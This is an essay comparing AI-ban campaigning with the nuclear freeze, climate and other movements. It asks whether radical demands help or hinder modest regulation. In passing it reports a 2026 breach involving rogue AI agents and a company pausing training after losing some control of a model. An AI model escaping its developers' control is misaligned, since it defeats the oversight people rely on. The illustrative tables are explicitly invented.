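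People involved in the Senate talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for the bill, according to LaCasse. This supports critics of ban advocacy who think frightening warnings work better than drastic demands. But Cruz had scheduled a session on AI before August, and Coxon didn't resign until 8 September, so the resignation probably sped up the work rather than starting it. The sources were also anonymous, and any Republican negotiators among them would much rather credit a worried engineer than Bernie Sanders.

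OpenAI's pauses could have made legislators either more or less willing to regulate AI. When a leading company stops training because it has lost some control of a model, the danger looks real and a pause looks practical. But the decision also suggests that companies will stop without a law. Johnson made roughly that argument when he said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should."

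### Why timing can't settle it

Cantwell's change of position shows the problem. Suppose strictness runs from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a ban), and she moved from 3 in the spring to 6 in October. Each row below explains the change equally well. The numbers are invented.

| If ban advocacy | Effect of the breach, the resignation and the companies' warnings | Effect of ban advocacy | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
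| Helped | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| Did nothing | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Hurt | +4 | −1 | +3 |

Comparing Cantwell's position before and after September shows only the last column. In the bottom row, she would have gone further without the ban campaign but still ends up stricter than she began. So neither the stricter proposals after September nor their failure to pass proves whether the campaign helped or hurt.

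The ban bill also shared some causes with the milder ones. Sanders's office cited the July breach as a reason for the bill, along with promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop if their systems became too dangerous. Hawley and Blumenthal cited rogue agents too. If a breach leads some legislators to propose a ban and others to propose testing, drastic and modest bills will appear together even when neither affects the other.

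However, treating every other event as a rival explanation to ban advocacy could be unfair to campaigners. They spent years warning that AI companies might lose control of their systems. Legislators who had heard these warnings may have taken the July breach more seriously, and executives may have felt safer calling for a slowdown because others had already asked for much more. If so, some of the breach's effect is due to the campaigners, though perhaps more to their warnings than to their demand for a ban.

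### Britain

In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers backed Alex Sobel's bill for a ban, much more support than Sanders had in Congress, but the government rejected it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the British and American bills to a shared fear that powerful systems are escaping human control.

Modest regulation has made little progress there either. Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models before ControlAI began approaching lawmakers in December 2024. By December 2026, the government still hadn't introduced a bill. Lawmakers kept signing ControlAI's statement, and a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September. Campaigning doesn't seem to have discouraged lawmakers from supporting regulation, but it hasn't persuaded ministers to legislate.

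On 30 November, two months after refusing a ban, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for humans to keep control of AI. This could look like a concession to the campaigners, because he was now offering something smaller. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. ControlAI's supporters should welcome several of these modest measures.

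However, Burnham also warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and the summer's incidents had given him reasons to worry about that independently of Sobel. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that he wants international principles to come before a British AI bill. For lawmakers who asked for binding rules at home, this may be worse than a refusal, because ministers can now postpone a British law for as long as international talks continue.

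## The nuclear freeze and disarmament campaigns

The AI bills are too recent to show how demanding a ban affects modest measures over the long run, but campaigns against nuclear weapons began decades ago. In the early 1980s the American freeze movement asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop making nuclear weapons. It never achieved that, but it probably brought arms talks forward, and there is little sign that it made smaller limits on weapons harder to win. Its biggest problem was that politicians could vote for a weakened freeze and then fund new missiles.

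### Forsberg's proposal

By 1979, the American defence researcher Randall Forsberg thought American peace groups were confusing people by asking for everything from the cancellation of one weapon to total disarmament. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987*, from the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, she recalls telling a conference of 600 activists to unite behind a single demand. It had to be bigger than stopping one weapon and smaller than disarmament, because she believed that neither small nor utopian demands would turn people into activists.

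The goal of the freeze "had to be simple, effective and bilateral", Forsberg says in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* (1982). According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* (2010), several peace groups were already promoting a moratorium on American weapons alone, but Forsberg predicted that most Americans would support a two-sided version. Her four-page *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* (1980) asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

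In *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, Cortright (2022) approvingly quotes the historian Henry Maar's description of the freeze as "at once both conservative and radical". The freeze would have required both sides to stop building new weapons, but not to give up existing ones. That makes it more like a pause on AI than a permanent ban. The organisers also worked hard to look respectable, and put their headquarters in St. Louis rather than on the East Coast.

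### Popular support

The freeze first went to voters in November 1980, when 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts approved it. On 12 June 1982, nearly a million people rallied for a freeze in New York, in what was then the largest political rally in American history. Later that year, the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which together held about a third of the electorate. All the states except Arizona approved it.

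Wittner also cites five polls from 1983, in which an average of 72% of Americans supported the freeze and 20% opposed it. The Sanders and Casar proposal polled almost as well in September 2026.

Many people who wanted a freeze also voted for politicians who didn't. Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that the 1980 freeze referendum passed in 30 of the 33 Massachusetts communities that Ronald Reagan won that day. Two years later, Californians approved a freeze by 52% to 48% and elected a senator, Pete Wilson, who had opposed it. A politician could safely conclude that opposing the freeze would lose few votes, and a senator today might conclude the same about opposing a ban on superintelligence.

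### The administration fights back

Reagan came to office planning a large nuclear build-up, and his staff took the freeze movement very seriously. Robert McFarlane, who later became national security adviser, chaired a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies to oppose the movement. In Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, McFarlane recalls ordering the officials and their deputies to each make at least four public appearances within thirty days.

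White House memos that Maar found in the Reagan Library show a subtler strategy. One aide argued that the administration would not co-opt much of the movement unless it adopted the word "freeze" for its own policy. Another advised against mocking supporters, because their beliefs might have deep moral roots. Some conservatives hated this approach. Terry Dolan, who ran a conservative campaign group, complained that "the 'peace' movement has co-opted the administration".

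Reagan was less careful in public. In November 1982 he said that "foreign agents" had helped instigate the campaign, citing two *Reader's Digest* articles and a report by the House Intelligence Committee. The committee's chairman replied that FBI and CIA officials had said there was no evidence that the Soviets directed or manipulated the movement. A declassified FBI report confirmed this in March 1983. The television preacher Jerry Falwell bought newspaper advertisements attacking "freezeniks" and "unilateral disarmers", although the freeze would have bound both sides.

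These attacks, which resemble the use of "doomer" and "effective altruist" against AI safety groups, don't seem to have worked on the public. Support for the freeze barely changed from 1982 to 1983. Evangelical Christians, Falwell's constituency, favoured it by more than three to one in a Gallup poll. The polls measured support for the policy, though, and people may have liked the freeze while growing suspicious of the activists.

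Expert criticism probably did more harm. Forsberg blamed traditional arms control experts for telling Democratic leaders that a freeze was unworkable and that the country should keep modernising its weapons. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* called the freeze a "false answer" to a real problem. One reasonable objection was that a complete halt would block improvements that made weapons safer as well as those that made a first strike more tempting.

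The experts were divided, however. In April 1982 the Federation of American Scientists answered the charge that a freeze was unworkable by listing people with arms control experience who had endorsed the congressional freeze resolution. The list included William Colby, a former CIA director, and Paul Warnke, who had negotiated with the Soviets for President Carter. A hesitant member of Congress could therefore find a credible expert on either side. Legislators who ask AI researchers about a pause now are in roughly the same position.

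### How Congress absorbed the demand

Forsberg planned to spend several years building local support before going to Congress, but Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution in March 1982. Cortright, who was active in the disarmament movement, thinks the campaign had little choice but to go along. AI safety groups that would have preferred a first bill other than Sanders's are in a similar position.

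The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate committee kills nuclear-freeze proposal* (1982) reports the first decision in the table. The roll calls come from Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 590* (1982) and Voteview's pages for May, October and November 1983. START was Reagan's own proposal for talks on reducing long-range weapons.

| Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 1982 | Senate Foreign Relations Committee considers a freeze | Rejected in favour of a resolution supporting START |
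| 5 August 1982 | Should the House replace a freeze resolution with one supporting START? | Yes, 204–202 |
| 4 May 1983 | Should the House pass an amended freeze resolution? | Yes, 278–149 |
| 31 October 1983 | Should the Senate set aside Kennedy's freeze amendment? | Yes, 58–40 |
| 7 November 1983 | Should the Senate ask for a mutual halt to flight tests of new multiple-warhead missiles during talks? | No, 42–50 |

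The resolution the House passed was non-binding and much weaker than Forsberg's demand. It left American and Soviet negotiators to decide "when and how" to freeze, and let the United States keep modernising and deploying weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement. Under another amendment, the freeze would end if arms reductions didn't follow within a reasonable time. After 42 hours of debate, Democrats claimed victory and the Republican leader, Bob Michel, announced that "the pure 'freeze' has lost" (Mackay, *The nuclear freeze resolution*, 1983). In a statement, Reagan welcomed the amendments but called the result too inconsistent to support (Reagan Library, 1983).

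Less than three weeks after voting for a freeze, the House backed the recommendations of a presidential commission on the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Many members voted for both, so they could appeal to worried constituents as well as defence contractors. Forsberg says this "tore up the freeze movement", because activists concluded that support in Congress had been "lip service".

*How to Save the World* (Meyer, 2024) argues that such responses weaken movements because people stop protesting when the government appears to be managing the problem, whether or not it has solved it. Presidents have often used arms control talks to calm opposition at home as well as to limit weapons. The arms race can then continue with less protest.

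Reagan also sought to calm the public with the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against Soviet missiles, which he announced in March 1983 during the House debate on the freeze. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended the technology to him the previous summer as "a uniquely effective reply" to supporters of a freeze. Forsberg thought Reagan announced it because nothing else had slowed the movement. If she was right, the freeze campaign helped to produce an expensive weapons programme that its members opposed. Vote counts on arms control would not reveal this kind of backlash. Reagan also liked the idea for its own sake, so he may well have proposed it anyway.

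### Did the freeze hurt smaller measures?

The Senate's two votes in the autumn of 1983 offer a rough comparison between a drastic demand and a narrower one. About 41% of the senators who voted wanted to keep Kennedy's freeze amendment alive. A week later, 46% supported halting flight tests of one type of missile. The small difference suggests that most opponents disliked limits on American weapons in general, and that asking for less would have won over only a few of them. Months of argument about the freeze may also have put some senators off the narrower measure.

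The campaign against the MX missile did better. In December 1982 Congress refused Reagan's request to start producing it immediately. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) credits the freeze movement with prompting that refusal. After a five-year lobbying effort that ran alongside the freeze campaign, Congress funded 50 missiles instead of the planned 200. Freeze activists later adopted a narrower aim too, and helped persuade Congress to stop funding nuclear tests.

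These results are evidence against the fear that a drastic campaign will undermine a modest one. They don't prove that the freeze campaign helped, since the MX was expensive and had many critics of its own. In both cases, Congress had to make a binding funding decision, which left less room for the vague wording that had stripped the freeze resolution of substance.

### Did the movement change Reagan's policy?

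Reagan's language changed in April 1982, soon after the freeze resolution reached Congress, when he began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". He proposed strategic arms talks the next month. In 1987 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the INF treaty, which eliminated their countries' medium-range missiles, and in 1991 the two countries signed a treaty reducing long-range weapons.

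Wittner gives public pressure most of the credit for this. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, makes the narrower claim that the freeze movement forced the administration, which had wanted to finish modernising its weapons first, to start negotiating earlier. Once serious talks began, protesters had little influence on the details. *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf, 1998), an earlier statistical analysis of American decisions during the Cold War, found that protest was a significant source of decisions to seek strategic arms talks.

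In other explanations, the movement played a smaller part or none. George H. W. Bush said in 1992 that "peace through strength" had worked and that his side hadn't listened to "the nuclear freeze crowd". On this view, the Soviets negotiated because they couldn't match the American build-up. Several historians instead emphasise Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons. Little progress was possible before Gorbachev took power in March 1985.

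Both sides use memoirs and interviews, but Meyer warns that officials prefer to take credit for policy changes themselves. Their silence about protesters is therefore weak evidence that protest had no effect, and it should count for less than their admissions of political pressure. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, recalled warning Reagan that Congress "will not support key weapons systems without meaningful negotiations". Reagan's pollster, Richard Wirthlin, remembered fear of nuclear war as "a huge vulnerability" in the 1984 election.

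But many of the admissions concern Europe. In an excerpt on the History News Network, Wittner quotes Reagan recalling that early talks were partly a response to antinuclear feeling in West Germany and its neighbours. European protesters were trying to keep particular American missiles out of their countries, a more limited demand than a freeze. In November 1981, Reagan also proposed removing all medium-range missiles from Europe, but most Americans didn't hear of Forsberg's campaign until months later, so the freeze movement can't take credit for that proposal.

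The archives show more clearly that officials worried about the movement than that it influenced policy. Maar's memos show that the White House feared the movement and planned to borrow its language, but a president can change his speeches without changing his policy. Soviet records offer more direct evidence of influence. In February 1987 Gorbachev told colleagues that he would no longer make an agreement on medium-range missiles conditional on limits to Reagan's missile defense program, and called this a response to "the state of public opinion around the world". That decision made the INF treaty possible. *Unarmed Forces*, by Matthew Evangelista, argues that activists from both blocs had considerable influence in Moscow. Some former Soviet leaders deny that American strength frightened them into a deal, but they have an obvious reason to say so.

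The timing of arms control agreements doesn't show whether disarmament movements caused them. Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb* reports Wittner's argument that arms control has been most active when disarmament movements were strongest, but an alarming arms build-up can produce both protests and negotiations. The treaties also came after the freeze movement had faded, which Gorbachev's arrival explains at least as well as a delayed effect of the protests does.

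The explanations are partly compatible. Freeman, in *Dreams for a Decade* (2023), credits both grassroots campaigners and the two leaders' own hopes of abolition, though Thangam, in a generally admiring review, calls some of the evidence circumstantial. Knopf suggests that the movement helped bring out Reagan's existing dislike of nuclear weapons. The case that protesters got talks started sooner seems fairly good, and much stronger than the case that they caused the treaties.

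Starting talks also didn't give campaigners control over the result. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the Reagan and Bush administrations shaped the reductions in long-range weapons to support American military superiority. A government that answers demands for an AI ban by offering safety rules would likewise get to write them.

### The test ban of 1963

An earlier movement had wanted to stop all nuclear tests. Atmospheric tests spread radioactive fallout that got into cows' milk, and by the early 1960s mothers were protesting with baby carriages. President Eisenhower had preferred other ideas for arms control, but Knopf finds that protests in the United States and abroad convinced his administration to give a test ban top priority. The test ban movement achieved more than the freeze movement because it put a particular proposal at the centre of negotiations.

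The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Fallout from American and Soviet tests largely stopped, which benefited public health. Weapons development continued, and Meyer notes that the number of tests rose after the treaty took effect.

The movement then shrank. Meyer's theory fits this decline well, because the treaty removed a danger that parents could easily picture, contaminated milk, and left one that only specialists followed. The Vietnam War was another cause, as it took up most of the peace movement's energy from about 1965. A treaty banning all tests did not open for signature until 1996.

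Supporters of modest AI laws can point out that a campaign for a full ban produced a useful partial one. What followed is more worrying for campaigners who want an AI ban, because a law that dealt with the most visible harms, such as chatbots that endanger children, could satisfy much of the public while companies kept working on superintelligence. Polls suggest that many supporters of a ban would settle for safety standards.

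### A ban without the nuclear powers

In 2017, 122 countries adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 2021. No nuclear-armed state has joined. Knopf writes that the treaty's supporters expected this and hoped a ban would gradually make the weapons less acceptable everywhere.

Nuclear-armed governments objected that the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons would undermine the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop more countries from getting the bomb. There is little evidence that the ban has done this or that it has led to disarmament. No country has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty because of the ban, and no nuclear-armed state has disarmed because of it. Arms control has deteriorated since 2017, but Knopf thought in 2018 that it was already eroding, and blamed leaders such as Vladimir Putin, Kim Jong Un and Donald Trump.

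Knopf suspects that the series of meetings held before the treaty negotiations may have done more good than the treaty, at least in the short run. Supporters used the meetings to teach diplomats what a nuclear war would do to people. If this made governments more cautious, it did so by informing them of the danger, something critics of AI ban advocacy generally approve of. But fewer diplomats might have come if supporters had not been seeking a treaty.

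### How far the comparison goes

People on several sides of the AI debate invoke nuclear weapons. The 2023 extinction statement compared the risk from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI's leaders suggested that year that superintelligence might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. An opponent of pausing AI warned that a temporary halt to nuclear testing in 1958 had become a permanent ban. This is a poor example, because the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the United States soon followed.

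The nuclear campaigns are an imperfect guide to AI even when people get the history right, and the famous ones may have been more successful than most. In the 1980s two governments held nearly all the weapons, so an agreement between them could have stopped most of the arms race. A halt to AI would have to cover private companies in several countries. But as Meyer points out, American state and local officials had no power over nuclear policy, so a victory in Vermont could only show Washington what voters wanted. State legislators can regulate AI companies directly, and have begun to do so.

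The parties were also less divided then. The freeze had Republican sponsors in both chambers, whereas the Sanders and Casar bill has none. Meyer warns that winning over one party now tends to turn the other against a cause. He adds that a letter from Nobel laureates probably has less influence than it did in the early 1960s, which matters because the AI safety movement relies heavily on eminent signatories.

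Americans already knew that nuclear weapons worked, because the United States had destroyed two cities with them. In a 1981 Gallup poll, 70% of Americans called nuclear war a real possibility. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so campaigners for an AI ban have to convince people that developers could build it and would fail to control it before they can discuss how to stop it.

No consumer industry depended on new warheads. Some defence workers would have lost their jobs, but most Californians who voted for the freeze gave up nothing they used. PauseAI is asking people to forgo better versions of products that many of them use at work. People would expect to give up less under a ban on superintelligence alone, provided they believed it would not be extended to other AI.

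## Radical demands in the climate movement

Some climate campaigners have made radical demands, such as an end to fossil fuels, and some have used radical tactics, such as blocking motorways. Most campaigners for an AI ban make a radical demand but obey the law, so their closest counterparts are the campaigners for universities to sell their fossil fuel shares and for the Green New Deal, a plan to remake the American economy around clean energy. The British group Just Stop Oil, by contrast, used disruptive tactics to demand something that one of Britain's two main parties already supported.

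### Fossil fuel divestment

In 2012 the activist Bill McKibben called the fossil fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One" in *Rolling Stone*. His group, 350.org, then asked students to press their universities to divest, or sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. Earlier campaigners had mostly wanted controls on carbon across the whole economy and avoided demonising one industry.

Few universities divested from fossil fuels, and the companies' share prices hardly moved, but Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman think the divestment campaign succeeded in another way. In *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil fuel divestment transformed the climate*, published in The Conversation, they describe using software to map how topics spread through 42,000 news articles about climate change from 2011 to 2015. They found that divestment grew quickly as a topic and that milder ideas that had been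 marginal, such as a carbon tax, also gained ground.

Meanwhile, business newspapers began covering "stranded assets", such as oil reserves that companies own but may never be able to burn. Investors, insurers and the governor of the Bank of England were soon discussing McKibben's argument as a question of financial risk. Hoffman said in the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate* that few journalists had been writing about stranded assets or cap-and-trade (a market in pollution permits) before the campaign.

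The study shows that divestment and the milder ideas spread over the same period, but not that one caused the other. The think tank Carbon Tracker published a report on "unburnable carbon" in 2011, and McKibben's article used its figures, so part of the financial argument came before the campaign. The articles studied also begin just after a cap-and-trade bill failed in the Senate, when journalists had little reason to write about carbon prices, so coverage may have recovered anyway. The United States still has no federal carbon tax, despite the increased coverage.

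Schifeling and Hoffman also found that Naomi Klein's more extreme call to "shred capitalism" affected the debate far less than divestment did. Stop AI's demand that governments destroy existing models may be more like Klein's, while a conditional ban on superintelligence seems closer to McKibben's call for divestment. If the comparison holds, one sign that a ban campaign was working would be insurers and auditors asking what an uncontrollable AI system could cost them.

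Officials sometimes admit that radicals are useful to them. In the 1970s Russell Train, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency, thanked God for the combative environmentalist David Brower, saying Brower made it "so easy for the rest of us to be reasonable". No legislator seems to have said anything similar about campaigners for an AI ban.

### The Green New Deal

In February 2019 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Ed Markey introduced a resolution calling for a Green New Deal. It combined net-zero greenhouse gas emissions with better-paid jobs, stronger bargaining rights for workers and money for higher education.

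*The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal* (Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2019) reports two surveys of registered voters, one shortly before the plan became famous and one four months later. In the first survey, 82% of people had heard nothing about the plan, and 81% supported it after reading a one-paragraph description. Pacific Standard's *Did Fox News Quash Republican Support for the Green New Deal?* gives the Republican figures.

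| Republicans | Support in December 2018 | Support in April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 75% | 64% |
| Conservative | 57% | 32% |
| Watch Fox News more than once a week | 54% | 22% |
| Watch it less often or never | 71% | 56% |

Support for the Green New Deal among Democrats barely changed. By April, 58% of voters had heard at least a little about the plan, according to Axios' *The state of the Green New Deal* (2019), and among Republicans it was least popular with those who had heard the most about it. In one week shortly before a Senate vote in late March, Fox News's evening programmes ran more segments on the plan than those of CNN and MSNBC combined, according to Pacific Standard.

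Support also fell by 15 points among Republicans who rarely or never watched Fox News, so the network can't be the whole explanation. Gustafson and colleagues concede that regular viewers may follow politics more closely and have heard criticism elsewhere. The description Republicans read in December covered clean electricity, infrastructure and job training but left out much of the wider economic programme, so some conservatives may reasonably have liked the plan less after learning about the rest.

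The drop in Republican support for the Green New Deal should worry anyone reassured by the AI polls. Grist's *Wait, Republicans used to like the Green New Deal?* puts that support at 64% in December 2018, almost exactly the share of Republicans who backed the Sanders and Casar proposal in September 2026. The figures in the table imply that support for the Green New Deal had fallen to about 44% by April 2019. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work in environmental policy, said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that climate change had become polarized and that "we need to avoid this outcome at all costs". His movement has one advantage, which is that Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck have both signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, whereas the Green New Deal had hardly any support in conservative media.

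A later experiment, *'The Green New Deal' as partisan cue* (McConnell 2022), tested how much the name itself reduced support for the policy. It surveyed 1,203 people in the rural western United States in early 2021. Some rated an unnamed policy that would cut greenhouse gases, create millions of jobs and invest in infrastructure, while others rated the same policy under the name "the Green New Deal". On a scale from 1 to 7, the name lowered average support by 0.64 points. Support dropped from 3.2 to 2.4 among Republicans, from 4.3 to 3.6 among people with no party, and from 6.2 to 6.0 among Democrats, though the drop among Democrats could be due to chance.

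McConnell also told a third group about local droughts, wildfires and heat waves before naming the plan, but this made no clear difference. Fewer than 1% of the people contacted took part, so the averages may not be typical of the region, but random assignment still makes the comparison between the groups fair. An AI policy that voters come to know as "the Sanders ban" could suffer in the same way, and reminding them of the danger might not help.

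### Did it help to pass the Inflation Reduction Act?

A demand can lose support while making a less ambitious law more likely. In August 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, with about $369 billion for energy and climate programmes. Senator Markey's office later called the act a "significant down payment on the Green New Deal" in *Five Years in a Green New Deal World* (2024).

The Nation's *We Can Thank Green New Dealers for the Inflation Reduction Act* compares the law with the Waxman-Markey bill of 2009, a cap-and-trade scheme designed to appeal to business. Republicans still attacked that bill as government overreach, and it never reached a vote in the Senate, even though Democrats had bigger majorities than they did in 2022. The article credits the Green New Deal movement with making huge public investment in clean energy seem normal to Democrats and making it something they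 had to pass.

Matt Yglesias disagrees in Slow Boring's *How the Green New Deal became the Inflation Reduction Act*. Supporters summarised the Green New Deal as investment, standards and justice, and Yglesias argues that only the investment really survived. Investment in clean technology was an older idea, associated with the more conservative end of the climate movement. Joe Manchin, the Democratic senator from West Virginia whose vote was decisive, came to support the bill because it included nuclear power, hydrogen and carbon capture, which many on the climate left disliked. The bill also made new oil and gas leases easier to get.

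The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Yglesias accepts that the climate left got its issue onto the agenda and that the Green New Deal got people to stop talking about carbon pricing. He also recalls a Democratic veteran who had encouraged donors to support young climate activists. The veteran feared that a new Democratic government would spend its first year on health care, and hoped the activists would push climate ahead of it. Yglesias thought this was a very strange plan, but then saw it more or less happen. The radical demand therefore probably influenced what Democrats worked on, though moderates decided most of what went into the law.

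No Republican voted for the Inflation Reduction Act. Democrats could pass it alone because Senate rules let a simple majority approve bills about taxes and spending, whereas most other bills need 60 of the 100 votes. Rules on AI audits and incident reports would probably need 60. Climate campaigners could therefore lose Republican voters and still see the Act pass in 2022, but AI safety campaigners would find it much harder to succeed without those voters, even if the president didn't veto their bill.

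Laws that one party passes alone are also easier to attack. On his first day back in office, President Trump signed an order with a section called "Terminating the Green New Deal". In a memo the next day, *Guidance Regarding Section 7 of the Executive Order Unleashing American Energy* (2025), Vaeth and Hassett told agencies that the section paused certain funds from the Inflation Reduction Act and an earlier infrastructure law. St. John notes in *Trump freezes funding under Inflation Reduction Act and infrastructure law* that Trump had begun using the name for all sorts of climate policies he opposed. This is a clear case of an opponent attaching a radical demand to a milder law. But Republicans had fought cap-and-trade a decade before anyone in Congress proposed a Green New Deal, so Trump would very likely have attacked the law even without that proposal.

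### Just Stop Oil

Just Stop Oil, founded in 2022, wanted the British government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Its activists blocked roads, interrupted sporting events and threw soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*. In November 2022 they spent days disrupting the M25, the motorway around London.

Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and Ozden (2024) surveyed the British public before and after that blockade to find out whether it changed support for Friends of the Earth, an older environmental group that campaigns by conventional means. Sam Nadel, who leads the think tank Social Change Lab, writes in *Just Stop Oil may be reviled* that people who were aware of the protest became more likely to support Friends of the Earth. The effect seems to have been modest, since Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*,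 write that surveys around real events support the radical flank effect only "to a very small extent".

The study had no control group, because everyone in Britain could hear about the blockade. The United Nations held its annual climate summit that month, and news about the summit could also have made people warmer towards Friends of the Earth. Comparing people who noticed the protest with people who didn't helps a little, but those who noticed probably already followed environmental news more closely. The study is still valuable because it concerned real groups and a real protest. Its result is consistent with the laboratory finding that radical tactics can help moderates, but conflicts with *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, which found no such benefit.

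Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from a newer trial that does have a control group. In it, 2,573 British adults were each shown one of 100 real news articles about disruptive protests, while another 649 read nothing. Readers were more likely to name the environment as a top national problem. Support for policies such as phasing out new petrol cars rose by 3% from a baseline of 47%, but the share who called themselves environmentalists fell by 5% from a baseline of 54%. The policy result is more favourable to protesters than Vandeweerdt's earlier finding that coverage slightly reduced support for their demands. However, each participant read only one article, and nobody knows whether such effects build up or fade.

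AI campaigners can learn more from how poorly the public understood Just Stop Oil's demand. Berglund and colleagues asked 250 people in July 2023 what the group wanted. Although 83% had heard of it, only 17 people gave a reasonably accurate answer. The name probably added to the confusion, since it sounds like a demand to stop using oil at once. Only about 14% of the newspaper articles that mentioned the group also mentioned oil and gas licences, the subject of its actual demand. Many people will probably infer what PauseAI and Stop AI want from their names alone.

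Protest seems to have drawn attention to licences. The number of articles about them rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after a surge in coverage of Just Stop Oil. But in the months when the group got the most attention, journalists wrote about the group itself. The *Daily Mail* used the word "eco-zealots" in about a third of its articles that mentioned the group. Critics of AI safety now use "doomers" in much the same way.

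Ministers then used Just Stop Oil to attack the more moderate Labour Party, which also wanted to end new oil and gas licences. Grant Shapps, the Conservative energy secretary, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". In May 2023, more people supported a ban on new licences than opposed one. By the end of July, 42% thought the government was right to issue new licences and 27% thought it was wrong. Most of the shift came from Conservative voters.

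Berglund and colleagues attribute the shift to the government's arguments, especially those about dependence on Russian energy, because so few people knew what Just Stop Oil wanted. That may understate the group's role. Shapps's line worked by linking Labour to people voters already disliked, so voters didn't need to know the group's demands. But by February 2025 more people again supported the ban than opposed it, and Labour kept the policy after winning the 2024 election.

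### New laws against protest

Disruption had a more lasting effect on the law. The Conservative government cited Just Stop Oil to justify tougher rules on protest, and according to police statistics, officers used the new powers mainly against the group. In July 2024 a judge sentenced five of its activists to between four and five years in prison for planning, partly on a Zoom call, to block the M25.

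This trend began before Just Stop Oil. Parliament was already considering an earlier bill when the group appeared, and in February 2022, 63% of the public supported the bill's provisions against tactics such as blocking roads. When Berglund and colleagues asked in 2023 about non-violent but disruptive protest in general, only 29% favoured prison. Nadel writes that most people found the 2024 sentences too harsh, but Berglund and colleagues cite a survey in which a majority welcomed them.

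In March 2025 the group announced that it was "hanging up the hi-vis", ending its street protests because the government had adopted its demand. Nobody can show that the protests caused the change in policy. Nadel, whose organisation is sympathetic to protest, says it is "nearly impossible" to attribute a policy change directly to one group.

AI campaigners can avoid most of the legal risk by obeying the law, and Transformer reports that PauseAI forbids illegal activity. Some risk remains because laws written in response to one group apply to everyone. If Stop AI's blockades led a state to restrict protests outside company offices, the restrictions could also apply to PauseAI's lawful pickets.

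### The movements people forget

Campaigners who look to history for guidance tend to choose movements that won. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, told Transformer that he had been thinking about the British campaign against slavery because it achieved its main aims. A movement that demanded something just as drastic and failed would be less likely to come to mind.

Almost every large movement has a radical wing, so finding one in a successful movement is very weak evidence that it helped the movement succeed.

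| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a radical wing | 18 | 72 | 20% |
| Without a radical wing | 2 | 8 | 20% |

The full table shows that radicals made no difference, since they were present in 18 of the 20 successes and 72 of the 80 failures, or 90% of each. Someone who studied only the successes might conclude that radicals are close to essential, and someone who studied only the failures might conclude that they do harm.

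This objection applies to civil rights, the most famous example of a radical flank effect, and slightly less to the nuclear freeze, since it never won its main demand. Historians could test the effect better by listing movements before checking how they ended, then comparing similar ones whose radical wings differed in size or emerged at different times. They would also have to separate radical demands from radical tactics, which often occur together. The campaign against slavery shows why this matters, because moderates and radicals could both cite it as support. The committee that its leaders founded in 1787 asked Parliament to abolish the slave trade, not slavery itself. Parliament did so in 1807, and another three decades passed before slavery ended in most of the empire.

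### "Defund the police"

People tend to remember the radical demands that succeeded, and one way to correct for this is to look at a demand that many people on its own side regard as a disaster. "Defund the police" spread across the United States in the summer of 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. Some supporters wanted cities to move part of their police budgets to social services, and others wanted to abolish police departments.

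In a June 2020 ABC News/Ipsos poll, about a third of Americans supported the demand to defund the police and nearly two-thirds opposed it. Democrats lost House seats that November, and Representative Abigail Spanberger angrily told colleagues that she had nearly lost her election because of the slogan. Barack Obama warned activists that a snappy slogan could lose them a big audience the moment they said it. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who wanted more spending on their local police rose from 31% in June 2020 to 47% in September 2021.

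The slogan "defund the police" also hindered a milder bill. Senators from both parties negotiated over police reform for months before the talks collapsed in September 2021. Tim Scott, the lead Republican, said he would not take part in cutting money for the police. Cory Booker, his Democratic counterpart, said the proposals would not do that, and two of the country's largest police organisations agreed that no draft had proposed defunding anyone. An AI company's lobbyist could similarly describe a bill requiring audits as a ban.

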